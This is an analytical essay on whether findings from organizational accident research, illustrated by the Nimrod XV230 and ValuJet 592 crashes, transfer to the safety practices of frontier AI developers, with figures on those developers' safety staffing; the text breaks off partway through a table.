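# Where lessons from organizational accidents fail to transfer to frontier AI developers

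## What accident research teaches and what it takes for granted

An organizational accident is caused mainly by the way people run an organization, rather than by one person's error or one broken part. The British psychologist James Reason, quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Process vs Personal Safety*, distinguished accidents that happen to individuals from accidents that happen to organizations. A fall from a ladder is an individual accident, while a refinery explosion or a capsized ferry can usually be traced to years of budgets, schedules, reporting lines and habits. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have studied that kind of history since the 1970s.

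Many writers now apply the findings of accident research to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They reason that if cuts and reorganization could erode the safety of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, haste and commercial rivalry could do the same at an AI company. Whether that follows depends on the process that weakened safety in the older cases. An erosion mechanism is a repeatable process by which an organization's safety weakens over time without anyone deciding that it should. Accident researchers have described several, and each needs certain conditions to operate.

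### How safety wears away

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 slide of a coal tip onto the school at Aberfan in Wales. He repeatedly found that officials held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, that a conspicuous smaller problem drew attention away from the larger one, and that complaints from outsiders had no effect. Turner called the years before a disaster its incubation period. During this period, events that contradict the accepted picture of the hazard accumulate, and people overlook or misread them. Eventually one more event connects them and the disaster begins, but so much has accumulated by then that the last error hardly matters.

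Turner called this a failure of foresight. According to passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, powerful groups decide which hazards count as hazards, so anyone who sees a different danger starts at a disadvantage. Later users of his work often omit this point. Most practitioners took from him the simpler lesson that they should find precursors and act on them. A precursor is a smaller failure or near miss that shows how a larger accident could happen.

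James Reason distinguished active failures, such as an operator's slip, which have immediate effects, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that managers, designers or regulators created earlier and that may lie harmless for years. An understaffed maintenance crew is a latent condition. He compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only when the holes line up. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) also explains why the holes spread. Production earns the money that pays for protection, and its results arrive daily in figures everyone understands, while protection that works has no visible result. Managers who have gone a long time without an accident therefore see little harm in giving up some of the safety margin to increase output. This account includes both production pressure and false assurance from prior success. Production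 pressure is the push to deliver sooner or cheaper, which makes safety work look like delay. False assurance from prior success is concluding that an organization is safe because nothing has gone wrong, an inference that fails wherever serious accidents are rare anyway.

Taken literally, the Swiss cheese model leaves the alignment of the holes to chance, but the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought chance had little to do with it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, and unsafe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the motion of gas molecules. Because managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid overload, these variations drift toward the boundary of safe operation.

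Layers of protection can hide a drift toward unsafe operation. If somebody bypasses one of a plant's overlapping safeguards, nothing happens, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Rasmussen expected such safeguards to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. One of his examples was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the operation, from harbor design to scheduling to passenger management, had each economized within their own area, and none of them could judge the state of the whole. He argued that if an extra precaution had prevented the act that triggered the accident, another act would have triggered it later. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue, so he preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it.

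The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked how people could take part in such drift while believing they were being careful. Her book on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* introduced the normalization of deviance, which means coming to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed it. Engineers examine a departure and judge the risk acceptable, the next operation goes well, and the judgment becomes a precedent for accepting a little more. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the division of work and reporting lines keep warning signs from people who could act on them. Even when nobody hides anything, a summary of a summary can leave out an engineer's doubts.

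Outside oversight can also weaken. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this the erosion of independent oversight. After years of cooperation, a regulator becomes comfortable with the firm it regulates and starts trusting where it used to check. Finally, dilution is the thinning of safety attention, expertise or authority when an organization spreads duties over more people and tasks. It can happen even while the safety department grows.

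### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Nearly all of this knowledge comes from inquiries into disasters and shares their bias. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow objected that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed" and leave out similar systems that did not.

Accident inquiries seldom establish how common the conditions they identify are in companies without accidents, so their findings alone seldom show how strongly those conditions predict an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company in a hundred has a major accident, and that inquiries find heavy production pressure behind nine out of ten of those accidents. If eight in ten of the companies without accidents work under the same pressure, then finding it in a company raises the estimated risk from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If only one in ten of them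 do, the estimated risk rises to about 8 percent.

Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of thirty-three studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalization of deviance in every sector. They take this as a sign that the dynamics occur in any organization managing risk under competition. That may be true, but a mechanism present everywhere does little to explain why a few organizations have disasters and most do not. They chose their own three cases (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) for the richness of the records, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often such dynamics end in failure.

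Hindsight is the other problem, and Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers harshly using knowledge they did not have. Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) went further and challenged the premise that accidents are foreseeable. Working technology always has irregularities, he argued, and before an accident a warning may be indistinguishable from the rest. He proposed the term "epistemic accidents" for those that happen because a technical assumption turns out to be false, although engineers had good reasons to hold it. He expected them more often in highly innovative systems, where designers have less experience to draw on. If he is right, it will be harder to prevent AI accidents by paying closer attention to warnings.

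Researchers at Berkeley tried to correct the bias by studying high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work dependably for long periods. This helps, but a sample of successes is also biased because it leaves out failures.

### Four conditions behind the usual lessons

The usual advice is to investigate small failures, keep bad news moving upward and protect the safety budget. This advice comes from industries with particular features, and it depends heavily on four that go unnoticed.

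Failures such as leaks and cracked parts reveal something about the state of a system, and they can be counted. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," Rasmussen wrote, and he noticed that industries with different hazards use different channels. Workplace safety managers count injuries, which are frequent enough to yield statistics. Aviation and railways improve by analyzing the latest major accident. Nuclear engineers cannot wait for meltdowns to learn from, so they predict how an accident could unfold and check in daily operation that each safeguard works as reliably as the prediction requires. In current terms, injury counts are lagging indicators because they record harm already done, while tests of safeguards are leading indicators because they measure protection beforehand. The nuclear approach shows that an industry can still learn when accidents are scarce.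 But it suits plants where the hazard is well defined and engineers can work out the possible accidents in advance, and neither condition may hold for an AI developer.

Accident investigators can trace harm to a time and place. Turner's sequence contains a precipitating event, and inquiries work backward from it. Harm spread over many people or a long time may have no such event and is visible only as a change in rates. Occupational safety is a partial model because it also works with rates, but its managers know whom they employ and can record who was hurt.

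Rasmussen treated risk management as keeping a particular dangerous process within its limits. The typical safety task in his examples is an operational control, a safeguard between a known hazard and harm, such as an inspection, an access limit or a release approval. Safety research instead tries to find out how AI systems fail and how to make them safe, and nobody knows its results beforehand. A manager who cancels a research project therefore usually cannot say which hazard now goes unguarded, as they could after cancelling an inspection, so the loss is harder to prove and easier to deny.

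Many well-known accidents involve cuts to safety resources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the submarine *Scorpion*. The US Navy removed safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner, and later lost the vessel, though the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish why it sank. Growing companies need a different measure, safety capacity, which is the people, computing power, time and authority available for safety work relative to the work that needs checking. If a company doubles its reviewers while its releases quadruple, each release gets half the attention even though the budget has grown, so an inquiry that looked only for cuts would miss the decline.

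### The dispute over AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that the mechanisms behind organizational accidents do transfer to AI developers. They see production pressure, false assurance, structural secrecy and weak oversight operating together at these companies, which are young and build systems that are harder to inspect than a rocket or an airliner. Since the resulting drift toward disaster happens through compliance with procedures, a company could complete every safety process it has and still be drifting.

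They acknowledge that the full evidence for normalization exists only after a failure, so what they observe now is "consistent with" drift and equally consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They offer a partial way to tell the two apart. Revising safety policies after new safety findings, and strengthening or qualifying capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards), would point to learning, while loosening the wording after a competitor's move would point to normalization. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that they blur the difference between companies and states.

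They also grant that the framework was developed around physical machinery, where an engineer can measure erosion on a seal, while the line between an anomaly and normal behavior in an AI model is often unclear. They think this makes matters worse, since people can't correct a problem they can't see. They may be right about the danger, but the unclear line also weakens their diagnosis, because an observer who can't measure a departure from the standard can't show that people are growing used to it. Young companies may also still be developing the standard itself.

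Kroll and colleagues draw on systems safety, the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the interaction of parts. They argue that accidents can happen while every component works as specified, so a model's score on a benchmark (such as AUC, the measure in their title) cannot establish that the system around it is safe. They use "AI system" to mean the whole deployed arrangement, including review processes and incentives, and under that definition they see little reason to reinvent safety from scratch. The argument is persuasive for products in use. It applies less well to research at frontier developers, partly because Kroll and colleagues set aside hypothetical future AI, which is a large part of what safety researchers at those companies study.

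Kroll and colleagues are also wary of simple borrowing. They reject the idea, common among engineers, that a company can install safety culture like an operating system. They point to experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the group saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic without independence, information or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

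Sceptics on online forums go further, arguing that most high-reliability practices will not fit research and that adopting them anyway may produce empty ritual. The strength of this objection depends on the work being done. It is weak for controlling access to a model or approving its release, since these are repeatable tasks with something definite to check. It is much stronger against imposing a flight-deck routine on researchers who are trying to discover how a model might deceive them.

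Lessons do not transfer unchanged between the older industries either. *Safety management in different high-risk domains* (Grote, 2011) examines what hazardous industries can learn from one another and the limits of general methods. A plant in steady operation can reduce uncertainty through standard procedures, whereas a surgical team facing an emergency has to adapt as it goes. *Traps and tricks of safety management at sea* (Størkersen and Thorvaldsen, 2021) compares Norwegian seafarers with coastal fishers, who also work at sea in an industry with frequent accidents, but for whom regulators introduced safety management rules almost twenty years later. The seafarers reported heavy documentation and procedures that fitted the work badly, while the fishers relied on practical skill.

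### A test for transfer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy and concludes that finding a nuclear policy unlikely to work for AI is itself a lesson. To learn from a failed comparison with an accident, one has to state the accident's lesson as a mechanism, with the conditions it needs and the evidence that would show it operating.

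| Mechanism | Conditions it needs | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work competes with delivery for time, money or people | Shortened tests or waived checks close to a deadline |
| False assurance from prior success | A quiet record that reveals little about rare accidents | Approvals that cite the record in place of a new test |
| Decay of overlapping safeguards | Losing one safeguard has no visible effect | Individual tests that find safeguards broken or unstaffed |
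| Normalization of deviance | A standard, departures from it, and no prompt harm | Successive waivers, each resting on the one before |
| Structural secrecy | Different units hold the warning and the decision | A recorded warning that never reached the decision-maker |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The overseer depends on the firm for information or staff | Acceptance of the firm's analysis without verification |
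| Dilution | Duties grow or scatter faster than expertise and authority | Fewer experienced reviewers per release; unclear sign-off |

A lesson from accident research applies to a frontier AI developer if the conditions it assumes are present and there is evidence that the mechanism it describes is operating. If a condition is missing but something else could serve the same function, the lesson needs to be adapted. The lesson is misleading if following it would direct effort to the wrong place. The conditions alone show only that the mechanism is possible, and evidence that sound organizations would also show is weak support for it.

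In April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the aircraft, but one flight attendant died. The accident is a simple test of the popular version of Turner's lesson, that people should heed the warnings that build up before a disaster. The lesson relies on incubation as its mechanism and applies only if somebody could have told the warnings from ordinary wear at the time. Evidence of that would be a concern that one person raised and another set aside.

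According to Downer, engineers knew that the skins of some early 737s cracked, but they had reasons not to worry. They believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. If the skin tore anyway, straps around each ten-inch panel would contain the tear, and the design allowed for cracks of up to forty inches. Boeing had pressurized and depressurized a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the intended life, without a major crack. But that section was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, its metal sheets had partly unbonded, and Hawaiian salt water had crept between them. Small cracks joined into a long one. Downer writes that inspectors could look straight at such cracks without knowing how to interpret them.

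The lesson therefore needs changing. In its original form, it leads managers to look for careless inspectors, and the US investigators did fault the airline's maintenance. If Downer is right, it would be better to test the assumptions behind the tests, on old and badly made aircraft as well as new ones. A follower of Turner could answer that the assumption that cracks grow slowly was the kind of rigid belief he had described. A memo from an engineer who doubted that assumption and lost the argument would settle the point in Turner's favor.

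A related lesson is that engineers should learn from each failure. This was possible with Aloha because the pilots landed the damaged plane, which preserved the evidence. When a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up in 1954, its wreckage lay in the sea, and investigators could not work out that stress was collecting at the corners of the square windows. The authorities halted flights and recovered the wreckage only after another Comet failed from the same cause four months later.

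## The Nimrod crash: safety lost through budget cuts and reorganization

British engineers later turned the Comet into the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, and the Royal Air Force began flying the first one, XV230, in 1969. On 2 September 2006, XV230 had just refueled in flight over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. The pilots turned toward Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

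Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that had no fire protection. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traced the hazard to three design decisions: adding the pipe in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit supplied by it in about 1979, and permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. It gave an overflow during refueling as the most likely source of the fuel. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the crash, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed.

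The government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes of the crash. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), became the standard account of safety lost to cost pressure. The hazard had existed for at least seventeen years, and between 2001 and 2005 the ministry paid for a study that was supposed to find hazards of exactly this kind but missed it. Haddon-Cave summarized his explanation for this failure in the title of the review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

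### Cuts and change

The chain of events began with the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, in which the government reshaped the armed forces and looked for savings. Three demands for savings then overlapped. The government cut the defense budget by 3 percent in real terms over three years. It also assumed the ministry would save 3 percent of its operating costs every year for four years. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which the ministry created in 2000 by merging the support branches of the three services, adopted a "Strategic Goal" of reducing the cost of its work by 20 percent within five years. The ministry took expected savings out of budgets at the start of each year, so a team that failed to find them ran short of money.

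The figure of 20 percent came from General Sir Sam Cowan, the logistics organization's first chief, who told the review that it could have been 15 or 25. He had not assessed how such a target might affect safety, because he expected each proposed measure to get its own risk assessment. Haddon-Cave rejected this defense. Even if every measure passed, he argued, the number of them would draw time and attention away from safety. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because from April 2000 civil nuclear sites in Britain had to assess how a reorganization might affect safety before carrying it out. The ministry adopted a similar rule only in 2006.

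By the middle of 2002 the logistics organization had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but achieved little more than a quarter of its savings target. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, knew of no clear plan for reaching the target and told the review he had no idea whether it was achievable. He felt that an officer in his position had to "salute smartly and get on with it", so he sped the program up. The consulting firm McKinsey recommended cutting staff by 20 to 40 percent, and the organization accepted the advice while British forces were already in Afghanistan and about to invade Iraq.

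Haddon-Cave's evidence for distraction is mostly about people's incentives and priorities. Ambitious officers on two-year postings saw savings as the route to promotion. None of the twelve leading risks in the logistics organization's 2003 business plan concerned safety. Some cuts did affect aircraft directly. An internal safety report from the same year recorded that lack of money had stopped some modifications that would have improved airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely), although it maintained that airworthiness had not suffered. Haddon-Cave did not connect any of these modifications with XV230.

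### Who answered for airworthiness

In the 1990s the RAF had a Chief Engineer, a three-star officer responsible for the airworthiness of all its aircraft. He delegated this duty to a two-star officer, who delegated it to the one-star engineers in charge of the groups that looked after each aircraft type. If a non-engineer held a post in the engineering chain, engineers had to fill the posts directly above and below. A five-person audit team visited the groups full time and reported to the two-star officer. The Chief Engineer also chaired regular reviews at which senior officers had to defend the airworthiness of their aircraft in person, and one officer recalled that anyone who came unprepared would get "skinned alive".

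The ministry abolished the post in 2000, while it was reorganizing around projects instead of professional functions such as engineering. About a hundred "integrated project teams" each took charge of a type of equipment, and their leaders answered for cost and delivery as well as safety. The ministry removed layers of management above these leaders so they could act freely.

Haddon-Cave listed ten steps by which airworthiness lost authority and expertise. Full airworthiness audits largely stopped until late 2005. The committee that monitored fixed-wing aircraft had once met under the Chief Engineer. A group captain chaired it in January 2004, and a pilot with no engineering background chaired it in June. The RAF's flight safety inspectorate was merged into a joint center for all three services, which had no authority to inspect individual air stations. By 2005 the center was describing the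 airworthiness system as "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional".

Most of the burden for the Nimrod fell on Group Captain George Baber, who led its project team. He managed the engineering, spare parts, staff, contracts and budget of an aging fleet that was now supporting two wars. His team also looked after the historic aircraft of the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight. Because he was a qualified engineer, the usual practice allowed him to act as his own project engineer, so he both pushed for delivery and checked that the result was safe. The 2003 letter setting out his duties put airworthiness in the last of 31 paragraphs. His immediate superiors were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and he did not report to an engineer until 2005.

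Audits of Baber's team in 2004 and 2005 found its safety management sound. Haddon-Cave cited them as one reason not to blame Baber's superiors, who had little cause to suspect a problem. But he also complained that audits of military safety work tended to check procedures rather than substance, so the good results are weak evidence that the aircraft was safe.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

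A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in given conditions. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and Baber's team carried out the third. The defense technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

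Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. This assumption reduced their task to collecting documents that supported it and gave them little reason to look for contradicting facts, several of which were easy to find.

The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the Nimrod safety case. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system as protection in the area where XV230 later burned, but no such system existed there. That entry could discourage anyone from thinking further about fire. The safety case also stated that crews used the hot-air pipe only while starting the engines, when they used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet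 had about thirty such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 its operational aircraft were having one every fortnight.

Mechanics and aircrew could have corrected these mistakes. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. The people who wrote it could therefore miss hearing about the leaks and believe that the Nimrod had flown safely for thirty years.

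BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave found that BAE staff deliberately hid how many hazards remained unresolved from the ministry when they handed the work over in 2004. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Baber's team then classed the fire hazard as tolerable. None of the three organizations had properly examined the pipe, and each could point to the involvement of the other two.

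### How much the cuts explain

The safety case is strongly linked to the crash because it covered the pipe that set the fuel alight. The link between the cuts and the bad safety case is weaker. Haddon-Cave wrote only that the organizational pressures "go some way to explaining" the failures of Baber and his deputy on the aircraft's engineering. Staff at BAE Systems and QinetiQ, companies outside the ministry's savings program, made the same assumption as Baber's team.

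Some of the ten steps also came too late to affect the safety case, which was finished in March 2005. On 1 April 2005 the ministry removed the two-star officer from the chain of airworthiness responsibility above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". The later steps may have weakened the response to other warnings, such as the hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, but they can't explain the errors in the safety case.

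Haddon-Cave's chapter on the cuts also doesn't compare the Nimrod team with others. About 25 aircraft teams came under the same two-star officer and faced the same savings targets. Comparing their safety cases with the Nimrod's might have shown how much the pressure mattered, especially if some leaders had lighter workloads than Baber. Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases were generally poor. If he was right, his account better explains why the ministry was vulnerable than why this particular aircraft crashed.

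A more serious objection is that the decline began before 1998. In *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an anonymous critic traces it to a policy that an RAF supply department developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. The critic says this policy ran down the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s, when the Chief Engineer was in charge, and that Haddon-Cave ignored audits that showed it. Baber should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date. There was none, so he had to commission one, and in the critic's view he came closer to meeting his obligations by doing so than they had.

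The critic reproduces little of the evidence, so the date of 1987 remains an assertion. But Haddon-Cave's own chapter shows that the strain began before the reforms he blamed. In July 1998, before those reforms could have had much effect, an RAF team reported that the Nimrod force had too few staff, declining experience and falling resources. Officials dismissed the report as "crew-room level" comment. The chapter also describes how the ministry put off spending through the 1990s, after the Cold War, and built up commitments it could not fund. The fire hazard had also persisted through the years that Haddon-Cave regarded as the high point of RAF airworthiness, when the Chief Engineer's reviews were most rigorous.

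If Haddon-Cave is right, a fairly sound system deteriorated within a few years, largely because of reorganization, which can happen to a rich organization too. If the critic is right, the main cause was long underfunding, and a company with plenty of money has much less to learn from the crash. In that case, bringing back a powerful Chief Engineer could not have been enough either, since there had been one during the decline. The 1998 report supports the critic on the timing, but it doesn't establish whether the system would have failed without the later reforms. It seems safest to treat reorganization as having worsened an existing weakness.

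### Which links a growing developer could share

The lesson about budget cuts transfers least well. Savings deducted in advance and safety modifications that nobody can afford are signs of an organization with less money than its work requires. A frontier developer with rising revenue may show neither, and someone who searched its accounts for cuts like the ministry's could be falsely reassured. The developer could still repeat Cowan's mistake in setting a target. A release date or revenue goal can distract people as his 20 percent target did, if careers depend on it and nobody has asked how it will affect safety.

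Lessons about the Nimrod's age also transfer poorly, because worn insulation and repeated extensions of service life are problems of old equipment, and AI developers replace their models quickly. The way the hazard built up is still relevant. Engineers added the pipe, the air-conditioning unit and the refueling equipment over twenty years, and the danger came from combining them. An AI developer could create a hazard in the same way within months by giving an existing model new tools or wider access.

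Companies can reorganize without being short of money. Fast-growing ones do it often, and OpenAI has broken up safety teams more than once. The nuclear industry's rule of assessing a reorganization before carrying it out would suit a developer's access controls and release approvals, because managers can list the duties that somebody must still perform afterward, but it would suit safety research less well.

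The lesson about dilution needs more adapting, because Haddon-Cave measured dilution against a system that had once worked better. A young company may never have had a Chief Engineer, so looking for what it has dismantled could turn up nothing. It is more useful to ask whether someone with technical knowledge can stop a release now, and whether that person's career depends on the release going ahead. Hiring more safety staff does not ensure that anyone has this authority or independence. Haddon-Cave (2013) complained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the ministry had more committees dealing with safety than the United Nations, and that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what.

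The lesson about overload applies to frontier AI developers with little change. Baber's position could arise at any company where one person's duties outgrow the available hours, and company growth can cause that as easily as budget cuts. An auditor could look for the signs that Haddon-Cave found, such as one manager answering for both delivery and safety, or a job description that lists safety last.

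The self-confirming safety case is the Nimrod failure that transfers most fully to AI developers, and it may be harder to correct there. Everyone involved already believed the aircraft was safe and nobody checked the work, a problem that more money would not have fixed. A developer has no thirty-year flying record, but its staff could believe a new model safe because earlier ones had caused no disaster, or because the company had already announced the launch. At Kinloss a mechanic could have opened up the aircraft and seen that the fire protection did not exist. Few claims about a model's internals are as easy to check, so consulting the people who work with the model would probably catch fewer errors.

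Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would start from what could go wrong. The Military Aviation Authority still calls them safety cases. The name probably matters less than whether the argument can change a decision. At an AI developer, the best evidence of that would be a release delayed because of a safety case.

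## ValuJet and AI developers: safety staff in a fast-growing organization

Safety can weaken while an organization is growing, as it did at the American airline ValuJet. ValuJet went from two aircraft to 52 in about two and a half years, and then one of them crashed. Frontier AI developers are also hiring, whereas the RAF lost the Nimrod after years of savings. A company with a growing workforce will usually employ more safety staff every year, so it may look immune to the decline that Haddon-Cave described.

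### An airline that outgrew its checks

ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. It was carrying chemical oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when activated. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed them from other ValuJet aircraft and sent them back to the airline as cargo without fitting safety caps.

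The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named three probable causes in its accident report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). SabreTech had failed to package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet had failed to oversee its maintenance contractors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board's chairman, Jim Hall, blamed "failure up and down the line", according to Ramon Lopez's report for FlightGlobal.

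ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with eight flights a day. By December 1994 it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights. The senior vice president who took over operations and maintenance in June 1994 told investigators he had found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", poor maintenance records and a quality assurance director who could not handle the job. Early in 1995 he warned the airline's president that the system was under strain, and they agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year. The fleet still grew by 26 aircraft in 1995, to 48.

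ValuJet's own bases could do only the lighter checks, so it relied on three of its 21 outside contractors for heavy maintenance. One of the three, SabreTech, also used temporary workers from other firms. Of the 587 people who logged hours on the three aircraft the generators came from, only 145 were SabreTech employees. About two-thirds of those employees held a mechanic's license, compared with just over a third of the temporary workers. ValuJet had trained its ramp agents to recognize hazardous cargo, but neither company gave that training to the SabreTech workers who packed the boxes.

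ValuJet told the NTSB that it sent more representatives to a contractor that was handling more aircraft and tasks. It had three at SabreTech that spring. Two were contractors themselves, and one of those two dealt mainly with planning and paperwork. The representatives' job included keeping the work on schedule. None of them discovered that mechanics had signed for safety caps that nobody had installed. ValuJet could therefore have reported a steady ratio of representatives to aircraft and still missed this fault.

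The FAA also inspected ValuJet often, carrying out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections between October 1993 and the crash. But the inspector responsible for the airline's maintenance never completed an inspection of SabreTech. He started one in January 1996 but left after two or three hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. A regional inspection in 1994, a national one in 1995 and the first ten weeks of an intensive review in 1996 all left out ValuJet's heavy maintenance contractors.

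The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office, which supervised ValuJet, had asked for more inspectors because of the airline's growth, but his superiors refused. According to a staffing model, the office had enough people and possibly too many, but the manager said the model didn't account for an airline growing so rapidly. ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the inspector for flight operations had his only assistant testing them at all hours. The inspector told the NTSB that he'd had no right to ask the airline to slow down, since it was meeting its requirements.

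In February 1996, analysts at FAA headquarters recommended that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet. Some of their concerns reached the Atlanta office, but their report arrived only after the crash, a clear case of structural secrecy. At the end of February, the Atlanta inspectors wrote that ValuJet appeared to have no structure for handling its growth, and they stopped it from expanding. The NTSB judged that by then the airline had outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance.

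Growth doesn't explain the whole accident. The FAA's failure to require fire protection in the hold had nothing to do with ValuJet's expansion. The FAA's hazardous cargo inspections also fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995, which an FAA director attributed to new security duties and downsizing. After the crash, inspectors looked for hazardous-materials violations at the repair stations ValuJet used and found them only at SabreTech in Miami, so a badly run contractor was part of the problem. An investigation of one crash also can't show how many airlines have grown as fast without crashing. The link between growth and oversight is better supported, because the Atlanta manager raised it before the accident and the NTSB found that inspector numbers had not kept pace.

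### What the staff counts include

Some AI developers have grown even faster, at least in headcount. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. It had roughly 5,000 when it filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026).

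Few outsiders have tried to count how many of these people work on safety. The best-known attempt is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

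Olson called her estimate rough, and it is unclear who should count as safety staff. A broader definition could add the people who stop customers from misusing a model, protect it from theft or review the code around it. The number also varied widely between companies, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff before its planned expansion to 8,000 employees, it would need nearly 400 afterward to keep the same share.

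Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, is the kind of document in which a company could report how many of its employees work mainly on the responsible development of AI. Investors could reasonably ask for that number, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against that public purpose. The total number of staff, however exact, doesn't show what share of them work mainly on it.

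Job advertisements indicate where AI developers are expanding. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed open positions in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Research accounted for 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

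These percentages describe vacancies, so they are weak evidence about existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. They did not count safety jobs separately, and such jobs could be classified as research, engineering or policy. Judging by their figures, safety's share of staff could fall simply because companies are hiring salespeople.

Published research is easier to count than staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from leading companies and universities, about 12 percent. But companies choose what to publish, and one that stops publishing research on making models more capable raises the safety share of its papers without doing more safety work. Other safety work, such as testing a model before release or controlling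 access to it, may produce no paper.

All of these counts also fail to measure experience. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had left. According to *One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026), at least four senior people, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. A company can replace such people and report the same headcount, but the newcomers will not know which tests gave their predecessors misleading results.

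### The same growth, measured several ways

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer grows from 1,000 to 5,000 employees over a few years, while its safety staff grows from 100 to 250 and its yearly releases from four to twelve.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times as many |
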